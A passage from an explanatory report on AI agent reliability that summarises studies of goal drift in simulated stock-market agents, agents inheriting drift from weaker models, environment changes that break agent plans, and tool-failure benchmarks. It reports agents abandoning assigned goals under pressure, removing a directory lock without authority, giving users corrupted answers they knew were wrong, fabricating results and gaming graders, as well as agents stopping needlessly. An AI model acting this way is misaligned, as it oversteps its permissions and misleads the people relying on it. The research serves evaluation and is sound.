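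An agent can reduce the burden of its questions by asking several at once, before it starts. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent arranging a business trip to London confirms the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline in a single message before booking. An agent can also save its questions for unusual events. KIberblick describes an example from the current *Model Spec* in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This question is far more useful than asking about every bill, because such changes are rare and a payment to the wrong account can be hard to recover.

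An agent should stop when it has no permitted way to continue, or when a question it needs answered gets no reply. OpenAI's 2025 text requires every agreement about an agent's scope to include a time limit, after which the agent does nothing more until the user confirms a new one. But an agent that stops after cancelling the old flight and before booking the new one leaves the traveller worse off than if it had never started. OpenAI asks agents to prepare for this before they take irreversible steps, for instance by backing up files and recording how to undo their changes. A booking agent could secure the new seat before giving up the old one.

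### Goal drift under pressure

Rules about authority matter only if agents follow them over long runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents keep to a goal in a simulated stock market. Each agent managed a fictional firm's portfolio, and each step represented one trading quarter. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the agent could not serve both.

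The researchers applied four kinds of pressure:

- news that the fund was struggling or that its competitors were succeeding;
- emails from stakeholders and employees who disliked the fund's direction;
- distracting technical questions on unrelated topics;
- favourable news about the fund's strategy, once the agent had started to drift.

None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal. They resemble the colleague's email with the order removed, except that the facts in them did not justify a different goal.

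Drift by action is the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ is the share in the run with pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

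Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 quarters, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Calling this the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case, so some of the drift may have come from uncertainty about whether the goal was meant to exclude other concerns. An agent told to make money might reasonably be unsure whether its employer also cares about polluted groundwater, but it should ask before it moves any money.

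### Returning to the original goal

In a second experiment, the agent had to change its behaviour to stay faithful to its goal. The system prompt set the goal of minimising emissions but told the agent to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion. The agent had to use a tool to check when this happened, then return to the original goal. By then it held more than 95% of its portfolio in profitable, high-emission stocks. It had to buy different stocks from then on and sell the ones it held, as the system prompt explicitly required.

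An agent could therefore drift by inaction as well. The researchers measured this as

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

where $\psi_e$ is the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks and $\psi_b$ is the corresponding share in the baseline. For example, an agent that ends with 70% of its portfolio in these stocks, against 10% in the baseline, has a score of 0.6 even if everything it bought after the switch was correct.

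Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, with no drift by action in 240 runs and only slight drift by inaction, even after a temporary phase of 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any added pressure. Drift by inaction was consistently greater than drift by action. Without added pressure, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but sold fewer of the old ones the longer the temporary phase had lasted, which a test of new purchases alone would have missed.

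In these cases, the agents failed mainly by keeping a plan that no longer served their goal, rather than by adopting a new goal.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower for most models, so distance from the original instructions explains little of the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents imitate what they appear to have done before, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued runs that GPT-4o mini had begun, it drifted by action for the first time.

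### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same market. They measured drift from the agent's current holdings:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{aligned}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{aligned}}$ is the money invested in line with the goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ the money invested against it and $B_{\text{total}}$ the total budget. An agent with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and it can return to zero by correcting its portfolio. The earlier scores accumulated over the run and compared it with a baseline, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

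Every newer model had a drift score of zero, apart from minor fluctuations, over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal. The researchers then gave these models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked them to manage the fund for ten more quarters. Many continued the drift, although the system prompt still stated the original goal.

A separate experiment tested the opposite fault. A model maximised profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. It continued for ten more quarters under pressure to keep pursuing profits.

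| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually adopted the new goal |
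| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Qwen3-235B failed both tests, and it may have failed both because it imitated the earlier steps. Those steps conflicted with an unchanged goal in the takeover and with a new goal after the edit. The edit was hard to notice because no new message announced it. Even so, a benchmark that only rewards agents for resisting pressure would count sticking to the old goal as a strength.

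Models also continued inherited drift by failing to act. In another test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and managed the fund for ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the other newer models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings. Unclear instructions may explain part of this. In the takeover under pressure, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when told in the system prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already owned.

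How reliably a model ranked the system prompt above user messages was a poor predictor of goal drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, despite its poor results elsewhere, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. An agent can correctly rank two explicit instructions and still take its goal from its own record, which contains no instruction to rank.

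Menon and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. They also used only ten runs per condition in the simulated stock market and a single drifted run for the takeover under pressure. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well after a takeover. But drift scores don't measure whether an agent should have kept its goal. In the emergency room, agents were assigned to treat insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent with a perfect score had kept its assigned goal, but many people would think it should have objected to that goal or refused it.

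### When an obstacle may be a prohibition

An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing the right goal. Suppose it has to save a report and finds that the directory is read-only, as in one benchmark of failed assumptions. Someone may have set the permissions by mistake, or an administrator may have locked the directory to protect its contents. The error message can be the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from it whether it is supposed to write there.

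Often the agent doesn't need to find out which explanation is right. If the user doesn't mind where the report goes and the agent may write to another folder, it can save the report there in either case. The explanation matters when the agent can only proceed by altering the restriction or gaining access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's 2025 text lists expanded permissions among the side effects an agent should minimise. Mowshowitz reports that the current version adds a note against circumventing prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

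| Response | Directory locked by mistake | Directory locked on purpose | Credit if only completion counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the report in another permitted folder | Right | Right | Yes |
| Removes the lock without authority | Wrong, though perhaps harmless | Wrong | Yes |
| Asks or reports the problem when a permitted folder is available | Needless | Cautious but acceptable | No |
| Asks or reports the problem when no permitted folder is available | Right | Right | No |

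A test that rewards any recovery gives full credit to the agent that removes the lock and none to the agent that correctly reports the problem. Training agents on such a test could teach them to treat every restriction as a fault.

The opposite policy, treating every error as a prohibition, would make agents useless. A timeout rarely means that someone wants the agent to stop. An agent can reasonably presume that a failure of availability, such as a timeout or a missing file, is a fault, and that a refusal of permission is a limit until a principal says otherwise. Some messages don't fit neatly into either category. A website that reports too many requests is temporarily unavailable, but its owner is also limiting how often visitors may use it. The agent should wait and then retry at a slower rate.

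An evaluator could run each task in two versions to distinguish an adaptable agent from one that merely gets past obstacles. In one version, the administrator could leave a note explaining that the lock is a mistake and authorising the agent to remove it. In the other, the administrator could explain that the lock protects financial records. If no other permitted folder is available, the agent should remove the lock in the first version and leave it in place in the second. An agent that always removes locks would pass only half of these tests, and so would an agent that always stops.

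## When a failed assumption breaks the agent's strategy

An agent that finds a directory locked learns that it had assumed it could write there. Most plans depend on many such assumptions, and the task's instructions rarely mention them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* introduced AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a method for finding these assumptions and making them false. AGNI applies the false-assumption definition of a trigger to command-line agents. The user's goal stays the same, so only the plan has to change.

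### How AGNI builds a test

Each task has an instruction, a software environment and a script that grades the result. AGNI changes only the environment, and it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 studies the attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it may do and how the environment responds.
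3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would each make one assumption false, then writes a modified environment and a new solution to match.
4. AGNI runs both solutions in the modified environment. It keeps the change only if the old solution fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the modified task eight times with no notice of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show that the agent dealt with the change, and no attempt may try to trick the grader.

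In one task, the agent must count the log lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. Searching the files for each word works if they use the common text encoding UTF-8. AGNI stored them as UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so the same searches ran without an error but found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5, usually the stronger model, also treated the zero counts as suspicious in one of its runs, but it repeated the searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

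The fourth step excludes changes that don't matter, such as renaming a file that nobody uses, and changes that make the task impossible. But relying on one model also limits what the test covers. GPT-5.5 solved every modified task at least once, so the test leaves out changes that would always make that model fail, which probably raises its score. The test also leaves out assumptions that only other models make.

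Other models could have avoided the changes by working differently, but they rarely did. Agents used the altered component in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and bypassed it in at most 2.7% of successful runs. GPT-5.5 rated how plausibly each of the 345 changes could arise in practice, and gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The adaptation gap and the effect of disclosure

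The researchers measured success on three versions of each task: the original, the modified one, and the modified one with a note that describes the change without suggesting a workaround. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the success rates on these versions, then

$$\text{adaptation gap} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

$$\text{disclosure gain} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

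$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{disclosure gain}}{\text{adaptation gap}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, and on 60% of the modified ones without a note and 81% with one. The adaptation gap is 30 points and the disclosure gain is 21, so the note recovers 70% of the loss.

Seven models attempted 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, with five attempts at each version. On the changed versions, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% for Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% for TB-Lite and from 56.2% to 39.8% for Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives each model's success rates, in percent, on Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2, ordered by success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

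| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Changed | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 73.8 | 61.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 75.9 | 46.6 | 29.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
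| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 28.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 21.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |

On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini beat both Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but on the changed tasks it trailed both by more than 12 points. The order of GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed. Someone who chooses an agent by its scores on unchanged tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for a setting where software changes often.

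The gap alone can mislead too, because an agent can't lose more successes than it had. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap was less than half of GPT-5.4-mini's, but it lost about two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths.

On Endless Terminals, telling agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what had changed. The rest was in acting on it, since agents that knew exactly what was different still did worse than on the original tasks. But part of the gain comes from knowing early. The agent gets the note before it starts, while an agent that discovers halfway through that a program behaves differently may have to redo earlier work. A deployer who knows about a change can get the same benefit by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

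### From observing a change to revising the plan

To find out where unsuccessful runs went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step of the changed Endless Terminals runs with the stages it reached:

- Observed: the output contains evidence of the change.
- Recognised: the agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- Diagnosed: the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to fix the problem.
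- Revised: a different method gets past the obstacle.

In one task, the agent has to pack two log files into an archive without folder names, but a hidden setting adds "raw/" in front of each file name. The agent observes the change when it lists the archive and sees "raw/error.log", and recognises it when it notes that the name is wrong. It diagnoses the cause when it suspects the setting, and revises its plan when it switches the setting off and rebuilds the archive. One GPT-5.4-mini run completed all four steps. Another recognised the wrong names but repeated the same command and then gave up.

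Grok-4.20 often failed in the second way. It recognised the change in 80.0% of runs, almost as often as GPT-5.5 (80.6%). But it diagnosed the change in only 55.3% of runs and revised its strategy in only 47.1%, compared with 78.5% and 77.5% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 also retried a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After a retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45% of the time.

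GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning turned off, which could explain some of the difference between them. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and adapted about as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks, so the reasoning setting can't explain all of it.

Agents that diagnosed a change before revising their strategy were more likely to complete the task than agents that revised without a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 succeeded 96% of the time with a diagnosis and 68% without one, and Grok-4.20 succeeded 64% and 20% of the time. Diagnosis may have helped, but changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

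Another problem is that part of the link between revision and success comes from how the runs were labeled. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels with access to each run's pass or fail result, and a new method counts as a revision only if it works. An agent that tries three sensible alternatives and fails with all of them has not "revised" its strategy by this definition.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring separately whether an agent noticed a fault and how it responded. The study injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading and travel booking, and ran six models on them. An agent counted as having replanned if its next action differed from the one that failed, whether or not the new action worked. A language model that wasn't told whether there was a fault judged whether the agent had treated a result as a problem.

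Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand to check the judge. On a yes-or-no question, the judge's labels matched Kraishan's in 85.9% of the trials that both had coded. Agreement was much weaker in an earlier version with three categories, so Kraishan dropped that version. AGNI's stages require even finer distinctions, which is a reason to treat small differences between them with caution.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, though they may sometimes have been right, because the simulated services produce their own errors. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often.

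Even an agent that knows the right answer may not use it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the results they received from web searches, code and other models. Agents adopted the corrupted web search results 68.0% of the time. Some agents questioned the corrupted result in their reasoning and stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the corrupted one.

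### Four kinds of tool failure

Every AGNI task has a solution, so an agent that stops always fails. But stopping is sometimes right when a tool is broken, and *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its benchmark, ToolMaze. The benchmark has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools for things like booking flights and checking share prices. Each task has one version where every tool works and four where a tool fails, each in a different way.

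The failures differ in whether the agent receives an error message and whether the fault is temporary. Without a message, the agent has to detect the fault from the data alone. If the fault is temporary, a second call will succeed, but if it's permanent, the agent needs another tool or has to stop.

| Failure | Example | Right response | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | The first call returns "service unavailable" | Retry | 81.4% |
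| Explicit, permanent | The provider has removed the tool | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38.1% |
| Silent, temporary | The first call returns a negative price | Notice the fault and query again | 27.7% |
| Silent, permanent | Every call returns a negative price | Notice the fault, then use another tool or stop | 17.6% |

The recovery rate is the share of runs in which an agent that encountered the failure responded correctly, even if it later failed the task for another reason. These averages cover nine models given a prompt with a warning that tools might fail.

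Retrying isn't always safe, even after a temporary fault. If a payment page times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a second attempt could buy a second ticket. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) therefore recommends giving automatic advice to retry only for calls that are safe to repeat. A booking agent should check whether a reservation exists before it tries to pay again.

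Agents were especially bad at stopping. Some tasks had no alternative tool and a permanent, explicit error, so an agent succeeded if it stopped, though as Woo and colleagues point out, the user still didn't get what they asked for. Without the warning, no model succeeded on these tasks more than 9% of the time. But the standard prompt told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping, so an agent that carried on with the remaining steps was partly following instructions. With the warning prompt, which told agents to stop and report the problem if no approach would work, success rose from 9% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

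ToolMaze sets the type of failure in advance. If failures instead came and went at random, an agent that retries everything could look adaptable just because the fault cleared. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also sets in advance whether an episode calls for retrying, switching tools or stopping. Injecting faults into existing benchmarks lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. But the final scores exclude the episodes that called for stopping, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

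### What a warning can do

The warning prompt helped most models, though by very different amounts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, average task success across the four kinds of failure rose from 21.9% to 42.0%, still far below the 77.0% it reached when nothing failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 6.75% to 43.25% on silent, temporary failures, while MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve on them.

Besides the warning, this prompt told agents to check whether returned data made sense and suggested that different combinations of tools might work, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped. Zhu and colleagues added it only to tasks with failures, so they can't tell whether it also makes agents distrust tools that work. A booking agent that queries every fare three times would do well on ToolMaze's temporary failures but waste time when its tools work.

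General advice to be careful may not be enough. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, and it made no clear difference to how often they noticed faults. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received wrong but normal-looking numbers gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time, even though they were warned that the result was suspect. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. These agents seem to have needed permission not to answer more than evidence of a fault.

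The position of an error message in the conversation can also change what an agent does. Woo and colleagues gave models errors that no retry could fix, such as a denied permission. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when it received the error in the ordinary way. It stopped in only 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call from its context and attached a note to the user's request that gave the error and advised the model to tell the user what had happened. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Most other models showed little difference between the two versions of the note. Still, a low recovery score can result from the harness as well as the model.

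ToolMaze's silent failures are also easier to detect than many real ones, because its designers required that anyone could spot them by common sense. One example is a confirmed booking that has no booking number. Common sense wouldn't reveal that a €240 fare had risen to €320. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which used more realistic tools, between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, because the agent accepted faulty data the first time it saw them. Agents can detect some changes only by comparing many results, such as the hidden rule changes in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026).

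### Larger models, more reasoning and training

Larger models recover better from tool failures, but size helps more when no tool fails. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.85 points in task success when nothing failed, but only 4.88 points in recovery. Six models is a small sample for estimating a trend, and the models also differ in age and training. The recovery figure includes silent failures, which nearly every model handled badly, so it may understate how much size helps with explicit errors.

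More reasoning helped some models on AGNI's tasks. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised success on changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 22.2% to 35.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both models improved less on the original tasks, so the gap between their original and changed scores narrowed. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, succeeding on 74.7%, compared with 70.8% at high effort.

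*When Successful Strategies Fail* also reports training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks. It compares training on original tasks alone with training on a mix in which half the tasks had a changed environment. The mix was either "unpaired", with different tasks in the original and changed halves, or "paired", with each task appearing in both forms. The table shows the model's success rate (%) on separate test tasks from Endless Terminals.

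| Training | Original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Original tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Half changed, unpaired | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Half changed, paired | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Half changed, paired, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Training on original tasks improved the model on both the original and changed versions, but widened the gap between them because success on the original version rose much more. Replacing half of those tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and barely reduced it on original ones. Paired training beat unpaired training on both versions but had a slightly larger gap, so choosing a model by the gap alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

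Training can produce this improvement without changed environments. A method called ECHO, which also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output, reached 26.3% success on changed tasks after training only on original ones. A model that can predict what a command should print may notice more easily that something is wrong, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. The benefit of changed environments was much smaller on TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source. Paired training raised success on changed tasks there only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

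The last row of the table shows results when the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This helped, but rewarding particular patterns of labels and commands mostly didn't. One such reward encouraged the model to try new fixes once it had responded to a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label. With this reward, the share of failures followed promptly by one of these labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks dropped from 37.9% to 25.1%.

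Chen and colleagues found that giving an agent useful information when it needs it can help more than training. They trained Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks with injected failures, then tested it on new ones. Training raised success under failure from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when given notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry and how often recovery had worked before. The trained model reached 40.8% with notes as well. Success on tasks without injected failures hardly changed. However, the system updated the notes after each test task based on whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent often won't find out.

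Another limitation of AGNI's training tasks is that each contains only one deliberate change. An agent trained on them might learn to stop looking once it has found a cause. A real software update can move a folder, rename an option and change a text encoding at the same time, and the agent may not see the second problem until it has fixed the first.

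## How much evidence of a hidden change is enough

An agent can detect some faults from a single result, such as a confirmed booking with no booking number. Other faults only make ordinary failures more frequent, so the agent has to judge from a series of results whether anything has changed. Suppose a fare-search tool normally succeeds on 90% of calls and fails on the rest because the airlines' servers are busy. After an unannounced update, it succeeds on only 20%, but the error message is the same as before. If the agent switches to another tool after the first error, it will often abandon a tool that works, but most of its calls after the update will fail if it never switches.

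### Updating on each failure

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after any series of results. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

Suppose the chance of a fault is 2% before the first call, or odds of 1 to 49. A call fails 80% of the time with the fault and 10% of the time without it, so each failure multiplies the odds by 8. One failure raises the probability of a fault to 14%, two raise it to 57% and three raise it to 91%. A success multiplies the odds by 2/9, so two failures and a success leave the probability at 22%.

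This calculation assumes that any fault was there from the start, so in a long run the agent is slow to detect a new one. After ten successes, the odds of a fault would be so low that the agent would need ten failures in a row to think a fault more likely than not. If the agent instead assumes a 2% chance of a new fault before every call, the probability of a fault at the next call is about 3% after ten successes, and two failures raise it to 65%. The agent should therefore limit how much weight it gives to a tool's good record.

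The calculation also treats each call as independent evidence. But three calls within a second may all fail because of the same brief outage, and would then provide little more evidence than one failed call. A call made a minute later is more informative.

### How the costs set the threshold

The probability alone doesn't tell the agent when to switch. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $C_{\text{needless}}$ the cost of leaving a tool that works and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of staying with one that doesn't. If the agent has to decide now, it should switch when

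$$p > \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

| Cost of a needless switch | Cost of a missed fault | Switch when $p$ exceeds | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €9 | 10% | 1 |
| €5 | €5 | 50% | 2 |
| €9 | €1 | 90% | 3 |

The first row might apply when the alternative tool is free and seats are selling quickly, and the last row when the alternative charges a fee and the traveller is in no hurry. Two agents can therefore see the same two failures and rightly respond differently.

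The agent can also call the tool again before deciding whether to switch. Suppose each kind of mistake costs €5 and the tool has failed once. If the agent stays, mistakes cost 70 cents on average. If it makes one more call, then switches after a failure and stays after a success, the average cost of mistakes falls to 57 cents. The extra call is worth making if it costs less than 13 cents.

### Detecting change points

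Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the early days of industrial quality control. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the general aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. For an agent, a false alarm means changing its plan, goal or instructions needlessly, and detection delay is how long it carries on without adapting after a trigger.

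A simple rule for the fare tool is to switch after $k$ failures in a row. If each call fails with probability $q$, the average number of calls before this happens is

$$\frac{1 - q^k}{(1 - q)\,q^k}$$

| Failures in a row before switching | Average calls before leaving a working tool | Average calls before leaving a faulty tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 |

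An agent that waits for three failures instead of one makes about three and a half extra calls after a fault, but it raises false alarms less than a hundredth as often. For most booking tasks, the extra calls would be worthwhile.

The rule wastes some evidence, because one success wipes out every failure before it. A method called CuSum, which Page introduced for quality control, keeps a running total instead:

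$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \log \frac{P(x_n \mid \text{fault})}{P(x_n \mid \text{no fault})}\right\}$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest result. For the fare tool, each failure adds 2.08 to the total and each success subtracts 1.50. The agent switches when the total passes a chosen threshold. The total never falls below zero, so a long series of successes can't build up a negative balance that later failures would have to cancel before the agent detects a new fault.

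Shiryaev's method tracks the probability that a change has already happened, as in the version of the example with new faults. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that it detects changes with the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm. But this is only true if the agent knows how often changes occur and how likely each result is before and after a change. A booking agent usually knows none of this precisely, so its accuracy depends as much on its estimates of the failure rates as on its calculations.

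Small changes take much longer to detect. If the fault lowered the tool's success rate from 90% to 80%, each failure would only double the odds of a fault, and three failures would raise its probability to 14%. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's method takes about 500 observations to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the average of a noisy series. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) gives a similar result for programs that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards: the evidence needed to confirm a switch grows with the inverse square of the gap in reward, so halving the gap quadruples it. Few agent runs are long enough for a small decline to be detected, but a small decline also does less harm.

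Once an agent has detected a change, it has to decide which of its old results still apply. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for each possible length of time since the last change, which shows how far back the relevant results probably go. Another approach is to give results less weight as they age. *ParetoBandit* (2026) does this in a system that sends requests to different language models, whose providers sometimes update them without notice. If each result loses 10% of its weight with every new call, a result from ten calls ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. Machine-learning researchers use similar methods for "concept drift", where the relationship between a system's inputs and the right outputs changes over time. This approach doesn't require detecting a change, but it also discounts good evidence when nothing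 has changed.

A language-model agent doesn't normally run any of these calculations, and its context may hold only a summary of the results. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that summaries turn many observations into advice that can still sound authoritative after it has become wrong. For example, the summary "use the first fare tool" leaves out how often the tool succeeded and whether its last two calls failed.

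### Language models and uncertain rewards

Some experiments have tested how language models respond to noisy results by asking them to choose repeatedly between two options. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), each option gave a reward about a quarter of the time. The models almost always tried the option labelled X first, and early rewards made them more likely to stay with it. At its least random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. For people, the figures were 49% and 18 points. Gemini's large spread means that many of its runs stayed mostly with one option.

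This persistence did not reduce the models' expected reward, because both options were equally good. It would matter if the payoffs changed, since a model that has stopped trying one option has no recent evidence about it.

Other studies found that models reacted strongly to recent results. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people often switched after a rare outcome even when it gave them a reason to stay. For example, people who had chosen option A were more likely to try option B next after B produced a rare loss of 10 points (58%) than after an ordinary result (48%). None of the models did this. They chose whichever option had done best recently, which helps after a real change but leads to needless switches after bad luck.

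*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, on a task in which the better option stopped being better halfway through. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs they didn't shift at all. By contrast, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports sessions in which a model correctly reversed all its answers after a single error. These sessions show that models can switch at once, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected sessions in which the model did well on the very next trial.

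### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, is a standard psychological test of whether people abandon a rule that has stopped working. Participants match each card to one of four others by color, shape or number. The examiner tells them whether each answer was right, but not which rule applies. After a series of correct answers, often ten, the rule changes without warning. Continuing to use the old rule, called perseveration, is a clear case of missing a change.

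Experiments with language models seem to conflict. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on 102 cards, with 30 versions of the prompt. The models got between 27% and 44% of cards right, while people typically get 70% to 80% and choosing one of the three rules at random would get about a third. The models made no fewer perseverative errors (following the old rule after it had changed) as they gained experience with a new rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

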